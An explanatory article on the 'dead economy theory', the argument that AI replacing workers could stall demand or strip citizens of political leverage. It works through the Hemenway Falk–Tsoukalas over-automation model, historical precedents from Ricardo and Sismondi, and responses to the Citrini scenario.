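# The dead economy theory: would AI that replaces workers stall the economy or concentrate power?

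## What the dead economy theory claims

The dead economy theory is the claim that replacing workers with AI removes both the customers that firms need and the leverage that citizens have over those who govern them. The economy would then either stall or carry on without most people. The writer Owen McGrann named the theory in his essay *The Dead Economy Theory*, published in The Palimpsest in May 2026. The name plays on the "dead internet theory", the claim that bots now produce most online content, largely for other bots to read.

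Much of the argument is two centuries old. McGrann combined an old worry about spending with a worry about democracy, and based both on the prices investors were paying for AI companies.

### McGrann's argument

When McGrann wrote, investment in AI infrastructure totaled hundreds of billions of dollars, with trillions projected, and investors valued OpenAI at more than $800 billion. Sums this large make sense only if AI companies can sell into an enormous market, and McGrann thinks only the world's wage bill, the total that employers pay for human work, is large enough. On this view, talk of "copilots" and assistants is marketing, and the real product is a replacement for employees that costs less than their salaries.

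That inference rests on what investors hope for, and investors can be wrong. McGrann therefore supposes that the technology works as its makers promise, so that AI does most cognitive work at a fraction of the cost of a person. He then traces where the money would go in three steps.

A company licenses AI and dismisses much of its staff. Its costs fall, its margins widen and its shares rise. McGrann's example is the payments company Block, whose head, Jack Dorsey, laid off nearly half the workforce, citing AI coding agents. The shares jumped 25 percent in after-hours trading. Next, the dismissed workers, now without wages, cut their spending. The businesses they used to buy from lose revenue, and some adopt AI to save money, which puts more people out of work. Eventually the original company's sales stop growing, because most of its customers worked for other companies that have also been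 cutting staff.

The other half of the essay is about power. McGrann argues that democracy rests on an old and often forgotten exchange. Those who govern need the labour, taxes, military service and spending of the people they govern, and this need gives ordinary people leverage over them. If AI removed the need for labour, that leverage would weaken. An employer without employees would have no reason to bargain with a union. A state that relied on taxes from wages would have to raise revenue from a few corporations that are very good at avoiding tax. People would keep the vote, but would be using it to divide a shrinking pool of resources. McGrann notes, with some bitterness, that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has voiced the same worry. McGrann adds that autocracies make better customers for AI than democracies do, since their rulers face no election after replacing workers and also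 gain surveillance tools.

McGrann doubts that cash payments would repair the damage. He cites Anne Case and Angus Deaton's work on "deaths of despair", the rise in suicide, overdose and alcoholic liver disease among less-educated Americans in places that had lost their factories. But those places lost wages as well as work, so they are weak evidence about what happens to people who lose work but keep an income. McGrann instead proposes public stakes in AI infrastructure, antitrust enforcement and a tax on automated labour.

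Late in the essay, McGrann drops the assumption that AI works well. He borrows the economist Daron Acemoglu's idea of "so-so" automation, in which machines are barely cheaper than the workers they replace, so jobs vanish while productivity hardly improves. Firms may buy such machines anyway, because shareholders reward layoffs or because rivals are buying them. McGrann also cites Acemoglu's estimate that firms could profitably automate only 4.6 percent of the tasks in the economy. That figure predates today's AI agents, and it fits poorly with the premise of the three turns. The theory ends up with two possible causes, very good AI and mediocre AI. Both remove wages, but very good AI also makes society richer in goods, while mediocre AI adds little.

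In *The (real) dead economy theory* (June 2026), the science fiction writer Cory Doctorow admired McGrann's phrase but objected to his use of it and gave it another meaning. For Doctorow, an economy is dying when its markets and institutions move capital out of productive activity and into memestocks and bubbles. His examples are cryptocurrency, the flotation of Elon Musk's company SpaceX, and the closing of medical research programmes while money poured into AI. He accuses McGrann of believing the AI salesmen. In his view, the danger to workers is that an employer will buy a chatbot that cannot do their jobs and fire them anyway. The two men are closer on this point than Doctorow allows, since McGrann's passage on so-so automation describes much the same employer. Their theories still differ, because Doctorow's complaint is about wasted investment and would stand even if no one lost a job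 to AI.

### Income, spending and the worker as customer

Whether layoffs reduce sales depends on how money moves between firms and the people who buy from them. Firms pay out what they earn as wages to workers and as profits, interest and rent to owners. Workers and owners then buy what firms sell, which returns the money to firms. Economists call this loop the circular flow of income.

Gross domestic product, or GDP, measures what an economy produces in a year. Statisticians can calculate it from either side of the loop, spending or income. Spending has four parts: household consumption, investment (new machines, buildings, data centres), government purchases, and net exports (exports minus imports). Together they make up aggregate demand. On the income side, the labour share is the part paid to people for their work. The rest goes to the owners of capital, which is anything people own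 and use for production, such as machines, buildings, software and AI systems.

The propensity to consume is the fraction of any extra income that a person spends rather than saves. It is higher for people who live paycheck to paycheck than for the wealthy, so a shift of income from workers to owners tends to reduce consumption even if total income stays the same.

An imaginary country with no government and no foreign trade has an income of 100 a year, of which workers receive 60 and owners 40. Workers spend all of their income and owners spend 40 percent of theirs, so consumption is 60 plus 16, or 76. Firms invest the other 24, so total spending equals income. Then AI cuts labour's share of income from 60 percent to 50 percent. If income stayed at 100, consumption would fall to 50 plus 20, or 70. With investment still at 24, total spending would be 6 less than income.

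If firms keep investing 24, the gap remains and sales come to 94. That becomes the next round of income, of which households spend 70 percent, and the contraction continues until income reaches 80, where saving again equals investment at 24. Suppose instead that AI raises what the country can produce to 110 and gives firms enough new things to build that investment rises to 33. Households and firms then buy all of the larger output.

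| | Before AI | Stall: investment stays at 24 | Growth: investment rises to 33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 40 | 55 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 55 |
| Consumption | 76 | 56 | 77 |
| Investment | 24 | 24 | 33 |
| GDP | 100 | 80 | 110 |

In the stall, owners' share of income rises from 40 percent to 50 percent, but they still receive 40. Their income is exactly unchanged only because the workers in this example save nothing. In the growth case, GDP rises by a tenth and consumption rises slightly, but wages fall. The example leaves out other ways that real economies can close the gap, such as lower prices, lower interest rates and government spending.

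According to the theory, firms would bring about the stall even though their owners gain nothing from it, because of an externality. An externality is a cost or benefit that a decision imposes on people who had no part in it, as when a factory pollutes a river that others fish in. A firm that lays off staff keeps the whole saving on wages, but its former employees then spend less at many other businesses, and those lost sales are a demand externality. McGrann takes this point from "The AI Layoff Trap", a paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, which argues that in a market with twenty competitors, each firm bears a twentieth of the loss in demand it causes. The political writer John Ganz, in *Marx, Keynes, and A.I* (2026), traces the idea to Marx and Keynes. Marx held that competition forces firms into steps that damage the system they live in. Keynes saw that wages are a cost to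 one business and also the income that people spend at others, so a cut that helps a single firm can hurt all of them when every firm makes it.

### A stall, or growth without people

McGrann's three turns end in the stall, but in his closing pages he allows that GDP might go up. He defines the dead economy there as one in which plenty happens and "none of it requires you". The table shows why these are different forecasts. If GDP is rising, somebody is buying what the economy produces, so total spending has not collapsed.

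*We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* makes this objection to a similar scenario from the research firm Citrini, in which labour's share of income falls from 56 to 46 percent. GDP cannot rise while every component of it falls. The reply points out that the income workers lose goes to owners, who consume some of it and save the rest. Their savings pay for investment, such as the data centres on which technology companies already spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

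The accounting correctly rules out GDP rising while all spending falls, but it doesn't show that GDP will rise. Savings turn into investment only if somebody wants to build something. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* describes how GDP could fall instead. Owners who already have most of what they want may spend little of their extra income, however cheap goods become. If income moves to them from workers who would have spent it, demand can fall and shrink the economy.

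The opposite mistake is to assume that owners would never let machines replace everyone because they would then have no customers. In *Peopleless economy?*, George Malandrakis argues that owners who hold nearly everything, and have intelligent machines to serve them, would not need a mass market. He supports this with the billions of transactions between companies that have no product and no staff. The example is weak, since GDP counts goods and services and leaves out money moved between shell companies, but his argument does not depend on it. In the growth column of the table, investment already replaces part of what workers would once have bought. This could conceivably go much further, with machines building mines, power stations and yachts for their owners.

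The two forecasts could both come true in different industries or at different times. Shops and restaurants might lose customers while chip makers and builders prosper, or a slump might come first and growth for owners later. McGrann does not spell out such a sequence, and evidence for one forecast does not necessarily support the other.

### Where the argument comes from

Both forecasts have early nineteenth-century precedents. In *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* (1817), David Ricardo took it for granted that labour-saving machinery was good for every class. In the third edition (1821), he added a chapter that the encyclopedia entry *Machinery Question, The* describes as a recantation. He imagines a capitalist with £20,000, of which £13,000 goes on wages each year. The workers produce food and other necessaries worth £15,000, which leaves a profit of £2,000. One year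 the capitalist sets half his men to building a machine. Afterwards his capital is still worth £20,000 and his profit is still £2,000, so he has no reason to mind. But the fund for wages has fallen by more than half, to £5,500, and the yearly output of necessaries has halved to £7,500.

Ricardo thought governments should not discourage machines, because capital would go abroad and take all its demand for labour with it. He added that inventions arrive gradually in practice, and that owners who can live more cheaply will save more and in time hire again.

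The economist J.C.L. Simonde de Sismondi came closer to the stall argument in *Political Economy* (1815). He wrote that machinery reduces the number of buyers, "for all the ruined workmen were consumers". In his example, a hundred thousand women knit ten million pairs of stockings a year by hand. A thousand workers with stocking frames can make as many, yet the price falls only from 5 shillings to 4 shillings and sixpence. Sismondi allows for a hundred extra workers because customers now choose finer stockings, and another hundred to build and mend the machines, so the trade supports 1,200 people instead of 100,000. He also described the externality. In his account, a manufacturer asks only whether he can undersell his rivals, and would dismiss every workman in England to save five percent. He anticipated the propensity to consume, in substance, when he observed that a hundred modest households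 buy more than the one rich household that replaces them. Sismondi agreed that a machine did workers no harm where its cheaper product reached people who could not afford it before. He believed that the world was running out of such people, but the next two centuries proved him wrong.

His worry was part of a larger dispute over "general gluts", or whether an economy can produce more of everything than people will buy. Jean-Baptiste Say thought it could not, because whoever sells one product gains the means to buy another. Thomas Malthus argued in 1820 that it could. Ricardo agreed with Say, so he could believe that machines hurt workers without expecting a general glut.

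John Maynard Keynes later rejected Say's doctrine, but he was optimistic about machines. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930) he described "technological unemployment", which arises when people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called it "only a temporary phase of maladjustment" and expected living standards in the leading countries to be four to eight times as high a century later. Wassily Leontief was less sure in 1983, when he compared workers to the horses that engines had replaced.

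### Four claims and how they depend on each other

McGrann's essay runs together four claims, and each calls for its own kind of evidence:

1. AI replaces labour faster than people find new work.
2. Total spending falls.
3. Ownership of capital, and the income from it, concentrates in few hands.
4. Most people lose political power.

The claim about replacement is the most important. Like Keynes's definition, it compares how fast jobs disappear with how fast new ones appear. McGrann relies on Bharat Ramamurti, a former White House economic official, who thinks AI could do to American jobs in two years what competition from Chinese factories did over a longer period. If new jobs at similar pay appeared as quickly as the old ones went, workers would keep earning wages, and the other problems the theory describes would lose their main cause.

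Replacing workers reduces total spending only if owners, firms, governments and foreign buyers don't make up for what workers can no longer spend. Ownership can become more concentrated without a slump or even unemployment, because pay that lags behind output is enough to lower labour's share of income. But this concentration depends on who holds the capital. If every citizen owned an equal share of the machines, a shift from wages to profits would leave the average worker no poorer.

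The political claim relies on both replacement and concentration, and assumes that power in a democracy comes largely from economic usefulness rather than from law, numbers or the ability to resist. It is in tension with the spending claim. McGrann lists spending among the things that rulers need from the ruled. If firms fail for lack of customers, their owners have a strong motive to keep those customers solvent, and the public keeps some leverage. It loses that leverage only if owners can do without mass-market customers, in which case the economy need not stall. So someone persuaded that spending would hold up can reject McGrann's spending claim but has more reason to worry about the political one.

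## A model of firms that automate away their own customers

If layoffs destroy the market that firms sell into, as McGrann claims, and everybody can see it coming, firms ought to stop laying people off. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026), the paper from which McGrann took the demand externality, uses a mathematical model to examine whether they would. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, at the University of Pennsylvania and Boston University, released the paper in March 2026 and revised it in June.

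In their model, firms automate too much even though they see the danger clearly. The logic holds, but "too much" means more than would maximise the firms' joint profits, so firms can automate too much and still earn more than they did before AI.

### How a firm decides

The model contains one industry with N identical firms. At first, people do every task for a wage of w per task. Then AI becomes able to do the same work at a cost of c per task, so a firm saves s = w − c on each task it automates. Firms automate the easiest tasks first, and the cost of fitting AI into each additional task rises at a constant rate k.

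Each automated task eliminates one worker's job. The worker replaces a fraction η of the lost wage w (the income replacement rate) through new work, benefits or other sources. Workers spend a fraction λ of their income on the industry's product, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by ℓ = λ(1 − η)w. In the basic version, owners buy none of the product, and customers from outside the industry spend a fixed amount. The last column gives the values that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use for illustration, with the wage set at 1.

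| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Number of competing firms | 7 |
| w | Wage per task | 1 |
| c | Cost of AI per task | 0.30 |
| s = w − c | Saving per automated task | 0.70 |
| k | How fast integration costs rise | 1 |
| λ | Share of workers' income spent on the product | 0.50 |
| η | Income replacement rate | 0.30 |
| ℓ = λ(1 − η)w | Sales lost per automated task | 0.35 |

The firms make the same product in the same quantity and sell it at a single price, so each collects 1/N of the industry's sales. When a firm automates one more task, the industry loses ℓ in sales, but the firm itself loses only ℓ/N. It carries on until the cost of fitting AI into the next task uses up what remains of the saving. If α is the fraction of tasks it has automated, that point comes when kα = s − ℓ/N, which gives:

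Each firm's choice: α = (s − ℓ/N) / k

If the firms picked one rate together to maximise their joint profits, they would count all of the lost sales:

Joint optimum: α = (s − ℓ) / k

Subtracting the joint optimum from the firm's choice gives the over-automation gap:

Gap: ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

In the example, a firm's own share of the lost sales is 0.35/7, or 0.05. Each firm therefore automates 65 percent of its tasks, although automating 35 percent would maximise their joint profits.

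A monopolist would have no gap, because it would bear the whole loss in sales. With two firms the gap is 17.5 points, and it never exceeds 35 however many firms enter. A monopolist's first rival therefore creates half of the maximum gap, which is awkward for antitrust policy.

### Why foresight does not help

In the model, a firm's choice does not depend on what its rivals do, because their layoffs reduce its sales by the same amount whether or not it automates. The next table applies the model's profit formula to the example and shows one firm's profit per task, relative to its profit if no firm automated.

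| This firm automates | Other six automate 35% | Other six automate 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 35% of tasks | 0.061 | −0.029 |
| 65% of tasks | 0.106 | 0.016 |

Automating 65 percent is a dominant strategy because it earns the firm 0.045 more per task whatever the other six do. The extra automation costs each rival 0.015, or 0.09 in all, which is twice what the firm gains. When all seven firms do this, each gains 0.016 instead of 0.061. Workers also lose. Their average income per task, including what displaced workers recover, is 0.545, compared with 0.755 at the joint optimum.

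A public promise of restraint would not help, because each firm would still gain by breaking it. In real industries, however, firms compete repeatedly, and fear of retaliation can sometimes keep them to an agreement. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reply that a firm cannot easily check how much its rivals have automated, and that retaliation cannot undo an investment already made. These obstacles look convincing for an industry of thousands of small firms, but less so for seven large firms that read each other's accounts and announcements.

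### When automation leaves firms poorer than before

In the example, AI makes workers much poorer but leaves the firms slightly better off than before. Whether firms would end up worse off depends on how much AI costs and how hard it is to install.

In the simplest case, there are no integration costs (k = 0), and each firm automates everything if s is larger than ℓ/N and nothing if it is smaller. Once all firms have automated, each firm's profit per task has changed by s − ℓ, which is a loss if s is smaller than ℓ. The firms are then in a prisoner's dilemma, because each earns more by automating regardless of what the others do, but all would earn more if none automated. For instance, if AI costs 80 percent of the wage, the saving is 0.20 and the lost sales are 0.35, so every firm replaces its whole workforce and ends up 0.15 per task worse off.

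With these spending habits, s falls below ℓ only when AI costs more than 65 percent of the wage. If AI costs less than that, owners profit from dismissing everyone. The pure prisoner's dilemma therefore applies to Acemoglu's "so-so" automation and fits poorly with the very cheap AI that McGrann assumes.

Integration costs make a loss more likely, because each firm pays its own in full while its rivals' layoffs reduce the benefit. With k at 1 and seven firms, the model's formulas imply that firms end up poorer than before once AI costs more than 35 percent of the wage. At 40 percent, each firm would automate 55 percent of its tasks and lose about 0.014 per task. The published example uses 30 percent, which is just low enough for firms to profit.

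If AI is both cheap and easy to install, the gap closes again, though it widens first as k falls. With the saving held at 0.70 and k at 0.65, firms automate everything while the joint optimum is 54 percent, a gap of 46 points. When k reaches 0.35, the joint optimum is also full automation, and the gap is gone. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas added a discussion of this "post-labor limit" in their June revision. In that limit, owners as a group no longer have reason to regret the layoffs, and the remaining problem is that the lost wages do not come back. The revision also limited an earlier claim, that firms in highly competitive markets automate at twice the efficient rate, to cases where k is larger than s. The trap therefore arises during the transition, when AI is good enough to replace people but still costly to install.

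### Falling profits as a test

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose looking in the data for profits that shrink during mass layoffs as a sign of the trap. They argue that a technology that cuts costs should ordinarily raise profits. They would look first at fragmented industries that use capable AI, such as customer support, software services and the back offices of financial firms.

Their own example shows how hard this test would be to apply. As automation rises from zero, profits rise until firms have automated 35 percent of tasks, then fall, but never below their starting level. Someone who looked at the industry before that point would see layoffs and rising profits, and might conclude that no trap existed. Falling profits are ambiguous too, because ordinary recessions also bring layoffs and weak profits, and price competition can pass the savings from any new technology on to customers.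 Profits below their pre-AI level in heavily automated industries, without a general slump, would be much better evidence.

The two economists do not claim to have found such a pattern. They write that layoffs have not reached the necessary scale and speed, and that the effect may stay too small to detect if displaced workers find new work quickly enough. They say their work identifies "a structural vulnerability rather than diagnosing an active crisis". If displaced workers moved into better-paid jobs, η would exceed one and the externality would change sign, so layoffs would add to other firms' sales and firms would automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think this unlikely in the near term, because workers displaced in earlier waves suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

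### Better AI, new competitors, lower wages and spending by owners

In the basic model, AI only makes the same output more cheaply. In an extension where AI produces more per task than a person does, the gap gets wider, though one might hope the extra output would solve the problem. A firm that automates more than its rivals has more to sell and takes a larger share of the industry's sales, which gives it an extra reason to automate. But total spending on the product depends only on people's incomes, so when every firm expands, none gains any share. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

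New competitors do not help either. In one version of the model, workers spend all their income on the product and integrating AI costs nothing. If AI costs 80 percent of the wage and displaced workers recover 30 percent of their pay, three firms would each bear enough of the lost sales to hold back. With a fourth firm, all of them would automate fully. If entry is cheap, well over four firms enter. If it is very expensive, few enter and none automates. In between, the fourth firm stays out because its entry would trigger full automation and ruin the market, and the other three keep high profits without automating anything.

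Lower wages restrain automation because firms save less by replacing cheaper workers. In a numerical example from the paper, the wage falls by half a percent for every percentage point of tasks that firms automate. Firms then automate about 44 percent of tasks, against a joint optimum of 26 percent, so the gap narrows from 30 percentage points to 18. More people keep their jobs, but workers as a group are no richer, because the wage has dropped by 22 percent for everyone still employed. By the model's formula, workers' average income per task is 0.54, almost exactly what it was when wages stayed fixed and firms automated 65 percent of tasks.

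Spending by owners matters most because the basic model assumes there is none. If owners spend a fraction r of their profits on the industry's product, each firm behaves as if it had fewer competitors, and N(1 − r) + r replaces N in the formula for the gap.

| Share of profits that owners spend on the product | Effective number of firms | Over-automation gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 0.30 |
| Half | 4 | 0.26 |
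| Nine tenths | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| Nearly all | Close to 1 | Close to 0 |

Moderate spending by owners hardly changes the result, but very high spending almost eliminates it. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider such high spending implausible. They are surely right about a single industry, since few supermarket shareholders spend nine tenths of their dividends on groceries. The answer could differ for a whole economy, because owners' other spending counts too.

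### What counts as a loss

In the basic model, every firm produces as much after automation as before, and the price falls until customers can afford to buy all of it. Unlike in McGrann's stall, only the industry's revenue shrinks, not its output. Anyone who still has an income pays less for the product.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add up wages and profits in money but don't count the benefit of lower prices. The omission matters most when AI is more productive than people. Suppose AI doubles the output of each task it takes over, and firms automate 65 percent of tasks. Output rises by 65 percent, so the price would fall by 39 percent even if total spending held steady. Workers' average income falls by 45 percent, but it still buys about nine tenths as much of the product as before. Workers remain worse off, particularly those who lost their jobs, and their rent may not have fallen. Still,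 most of the money counted as lost in the model goes to customers through lower prices.

*We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* similarly criticizes the Citrini scenario for ignoring what happens to demand when the price of services falls, and for treating one company's experience as a forecast for the economy. Anyone who reads a model of one industry as a forecast for the economy risks making the second mistake.

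The model also leaves out where the money that firms spend on AI goes. In the example, each firm pays AI suppliers 0.195 per task and spends another 0.211 on integration, for a total of about 0.41. That is not much less than the 0.455 of income that workers lose. Some of the integration cost may be disruption that nobody receives as pay, and AI suppliers probably spend more on chips than on consumer goods. But if the people who received this money spent half of it on the product, as workers do, they would replace about nine tenths of the lost sales. The extension on owners' spending does not account for this money because it covers only the automating firms' profits.

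In June, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas answered the broader objection that spending lost in one industry would reappear in another. They argue that wealthy people already have as much as they want of most mass-market goods, so their extra income goes to luxuries, which mass-market firms cannot quickly switch to making. Lower interest rates could in principle turn owners' extra savings into investment and borrowing, but rates cannot fall if they are already close to zero. Displaced workers also cannot borrow to cover a permanent loss of income. The point about luxuries explains why particular firms would suffer, but it also implies that makers of luxuries would prosper. Only the point about interest rates could explain a shortage of customers across the whole economy, and it depends on conditions that hold only some of the time.

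Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call their simplifications conservative, meaning that a more realistic model would show a larger problem. This is true of some of them. The model has only one industry, so it leaves out the way layoffs in one industry reduce spending in others. But it also leaves out spending that moves from one industry to another. The model covers a single period, too, so displaced workers have no time to retrain, and the two economists themselves expect income replacement to improve over time.

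### Later models

Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, dropped the assumption that automating is always the better choice. In their model, firms that keep a full team earn more from each extra customer, because people tailor the work, check it and take responsibility for it. Firms that automate earn less per customer but have a smaller payroll. Automating is therefore more profitable unless the market is large enough for a full team's extra earnings to cover its larger payroll.

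The size of the market depends in turn on how many firms keep their teams. Suppose a town's firms have a combined payroll of 100, workers spend 80 percent of their pay locally, and outsiders spend 120. If every firm keeps its team, the local market is 200. Full teams bring in an extra 30 for every 100 spent in the market, or 60 in total, while automation would save 55 in wages, so firms keep their teams. If every firm automates, payroll falls to 45 and the market to 156. Rebuilding the teams would then bring in only 47, less than their cost of 55, so no firm rehires. The same town can therefore settle with all its firms keeping their teams or with all of them automated. Banerjee and Wang show that this can remain true when wages fall, as long as the lost spending outweighs the cheaper labour.

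In this model, unlike the previous one, what firms do depends on what they expect. Firms that expect others to automate will do it first, and firms that expect a recovery will rebuild their teams, even when both start from the same workforce. A temporary subsidy could therefore move the town from the bad state to the good one. The model also accounts for income more carefully, by including what owners and distant AI suppliers spend elsewhere. Its weak point is the assumption that human teams gain more from a growing market, which Banerjee and Wang accept is false where AI opens up new products. In their numerical illustration, firms keep their teams if AI needs a fair amount of supervision. If it needs little, the outcome depends on their expectations, and if it needs even less, they automate whatever they expect. As AI becomes more independent, their result therefore moves closer to that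 of Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas.

Takuma Kimura changed the original model so that the income replacement rate, which had been fixed, depends on how much firms automate. If people who lose their jobs compete for the same vacancies, each further layoff reduces sales more than the one before, and a firm has slightly more reason to automate less when its rivals are automating heavily. *The Capability Transfer* (2026) reports Kimura's observation that, if firms are identical, the amount of over-automation is the same whether the cause is crowded job markets or lost skills. Crowding harms everyone out of work a little, while lost skills harm one firm's former staff more, but both reduce total spending by the same amount.

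Erhan Bayraktar, a mathematician at the University of Michigan, studied the question in an economy where households save, prices adjust and all output is used. The first version of his paper, *The Demand Externality of Automation* (Bayraktar, 2026), reported that firms may automate too much when the workers most exposed are those who spend most of their income. By July he had retitled the paper and made its argument more cautious. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (Bayraktar, 2026) compares two scenarios and does not claim that firms' choices are inefficient. Automation lowers consumption and the capital stock if it hits low-skilled workers hard, makes retraining more difficult, wears out existing equipment and enriches a small group of owners. It raises both if productivity gains are larger and ownership is broader.

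The bad scenario requires strong assumptions. Capital wears out roughly three times as fast at the level of automation firms choose, and Bayraktar calls the scenario a stress test. A rough comparison with American data puts the United States near the boundary between the two scenarios. Firms in this model sell everything they produce, so the harm comes from lower pay, less saving and obsolete machines, not from a shortage of customers.

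None of these models includes a central bank. Fornaro and Wolf (2026) add one in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*. In their model, AI can cause the kind of slump McGrann fears. Looser monetary policy can turn that slump into a boom, but AI also makes the central bank's choice between inflation and employment harder.

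## Whether spending across a whole economy would stall

In a whole economy, the money a firm saves on wages goes to someone else, though a model of one industry can treat it as lost sales for that industry. Suppose a firm replaces an employee who earned $100,000 with an AI system that costs $20,000 a year. The AI supplier gains $20,000, and the firm has $80,000 left to pay out, invest or pass on in lower prices. Total spending falls only if the people who end up with this money spend less of it than the employee did.

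### Where the lost wages go

Some of the $80,000 will probably reach shareholders, who spend part of it and save the rest. Saving can also reduce spending among workers. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points out that people whose work AI makes more valuable may save a larger share of their earnings than the people it displaces. If so, consumption would be weaker than the productivity figures suggest.

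If competitors force the firm to cut its prices, its customers keep the money and can spend it elsewhere, so a fall in one price doesn't harm demand. But when most prices and wages fall together, debts become harder to repay because the amounts owed stay the same. If wages fall 10 percent, a household that owes $300,000 on its home must work as long to repay it as it would have worked to repay about $333,000 before. Borrowers cut back, and lenders, who tend to be richer, usually don't spend all they gain.

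Owners' savings can pay for investment. In late 2025, according to Liberty Street Economics, the major AI companies' capital spending began to exceed their operating cash flow, and they raised over $100 billion in new debt. Savers who buy that debt are in effect paying electricians and chip makers. If owners want to save more than firms want to invest, lower interest rates ordinarily close the gap. But rates can't fall far below zero, because savers can hold cash instead. If a gap remains when rates can't fall any further, income shrinks.

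Governments replace part of the lost wages automatically, because spending on unemployment benefits rises and tax bills fall in a slump. Anything larger usually needs legislation, and companies can lay people off much faster than legislatures pass laws.

### The Citrini scenario

Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), better known as "The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis", imagines all of these replacements failing together. The investment research firm published it in February 2026, written as a memo to investors dated June 30, 2028, and calls it a scenario, not a prediction. Share prices fell anyway, and Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) described the dip as perhaps the first "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction".

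The story begins with business software. Companies realise that AI coding agents could rebuild the programs they rent, so they demand discounts. When they lay off staff, they also cancel the licences those people used. The software makers lose revenue, dismiss their own employees and spend the savings on more AI. Meanwhile, AI shopping assistants compare every price and eliminate the profit margins of delivery apps and travel sites. Dismissed professionals take worse jobs. A product manager who earned $180,000 now drives for Uber for $45,000, and so many others like her become drivers that existing drivers' pay falls.

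In the memo, the best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of consumer spending, so a 2 percent fall in white-collar employment cuts discretionary spending by 3 or 4 percent. Savings hide the damage for two or three quarters. Then software companies default on their loans, and lenders start to doubt that even borrowers with excellent credit records will repay their mortgages. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 percent and shares are 38 percent below their peak.

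Recessions usually end partly because firms stop overbuilding and interest rates fall. In this scenario, neither would help, because firms buy AI to cut costs. A company that spent $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its AI bill has quadrupled, but its total costs have fallen, and weak sales give it more reason to keep replacing workers with AI. The central bank can lower interest rates, but that doesn't bring back the jobs lost to AI. In the same scenario, federal tax receipts run 12 percent below forecast while politicians argue about what to do.

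The story leaves out where the $30 million lost by the company's workers goes. By the same figures, half goes to the company's AI suppliers, and the company or its customers keep the other half. The story uses "Ghost GDP" to mean output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates. Yet its technology companies spend $150 billion to $200 billion a quarter on data centres, and that money clearly circulates.

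### Replies from economists and analysts

In *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story*, the economics writer Noah Smith (2026) complained that the memo has no explicit model, so readers can't tell why the economy crashes. Other critics tried to work out what would have to be true for the economy to crash that way.

The economist Paul Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, accepted that AI could wreck an industry quickly, as streaming wrecked video rental, but could not think of a case in which this had caused a general crisis. The losers spend less, but lower prices leave everyone else with more to spend. The one exception he allowed was that losers with heavy debts might cut their spending by more than the winners raised theirs, but he saw no evidence of such debts. The last part of Citrini's story is about this problem, with $13 trillion of mortgages and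 well-paid borrowers who keep up their payments by cutting almost all their other spending. The disagreement is therefore narrower than Krugman's tone implies, and is about how many indebted professionals would lose their incomes and how fast.

In its reply, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), the trading firm Citadel Securities makes the familiar accounting objection that GDP cannot rise while every kind of spending falls. This answers "Ghost GDP" well, but in Citrini's memo real GDP also shrinks by mid-2027, which breaks no accounting rule. More usefully, the reply lists what a lasting slump would require: much faster adoption of AI, almost complete replacement of workers, no response from governments, hardly any investment to absorb savings, and unlimited growth in computing power. If firms automated very quickly, they would bid up the price of computing until people became cheaper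 for some tasks. The strategist Frank Flight returned to this point in April in *The Economics of Intelligence* (2026), arguing that investors had underestimated how much computing power AI needs. A shortage of computing power would slow the layoffs, but only until chip makers and power companies caught up with demand.

Marginal Revolution's *Is there an aggregate demand problem in an AGI world?* (2026) answers with a flat "No". It argues that AI would create new goods so attractive that people would buy them even while falling prices let them save by waiting. This is plausible for people who have money, but laid-off workers may want the new goods just as much and be unable to pay for them. Total spending would then depend on how much more the owners wanted to buy.

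Tax revenue might hold up better than Citrini supposes. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* notes that federal taxes take about 26 percent of the income of the highest-earning fifth of American households, compared with 21 percent for all households. If AI raised productivity growth and only that top fifth gained, federal debt after three decades would be lower by 49 percent of GDP than it would otherwise be. But many of the people who lose out in Citrini's scenario belong to that top fifth, so this projection describes a milder future than Citrini's.

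*We don't need to just make up fantasy stories* argues more generally that markets usually dampen shocks, so anyone who predicts a spiral needs a specific reason why the dampening would fail. Chen (2026) tried to provide such a reason with a mathematical model in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*. In the model, AI lowers labour's share of income by taking over tasks, while new tasks for people raise it. Firms with disappointing sales also automate more to protect their margins. Labour's share holds up if new tasks appear fast enough. Otherwise it settles at a lower level or, if AI improves faster than a certain threshold, collapses to zero.

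The collapse is the least convincing part. Firms in the model react when sales fall short of their expectations, so the spiral should fade once they learn to expect poor sales. The short proof of the threshold also has a problem with its signs, because its formula makes the economy more stable when the displacement effect is stronger. Chen calls the work a stress test, not a forecast.

### How a small shift in income could cause a slump

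In Fornaro and Wolf's model, which includes a central bank, a slump can occur even when AI is far from replacing all workers. In their numerical example, labour's share of income falls from 60 percent to 57 percent, and AI raises what the economy could produce by 10 percent. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate (the rate after inflation) unchanged, output falls by 7 percent.

Workers in this model spend everything they earn, so their purchases equal the wages firms pay. Owners have to buy the rest of what firms produce, for consumption or investment. How much they buy depends on their wealth and the interest rate, and if the rate doesn't change, they buy 40, as they did before AI. But owners now receive 43 percent of output as income, up from 40 percent. Output therefore has to fall from 100 to 93, where owners' income equals the 40 they spend.

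| | Before AI | AI, interest rate unchanged | AI, full employment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 93 | 110 |
| Owners' income | 40 | 40 | 47 |
| Workers' income | 60 | 53 | 63 |

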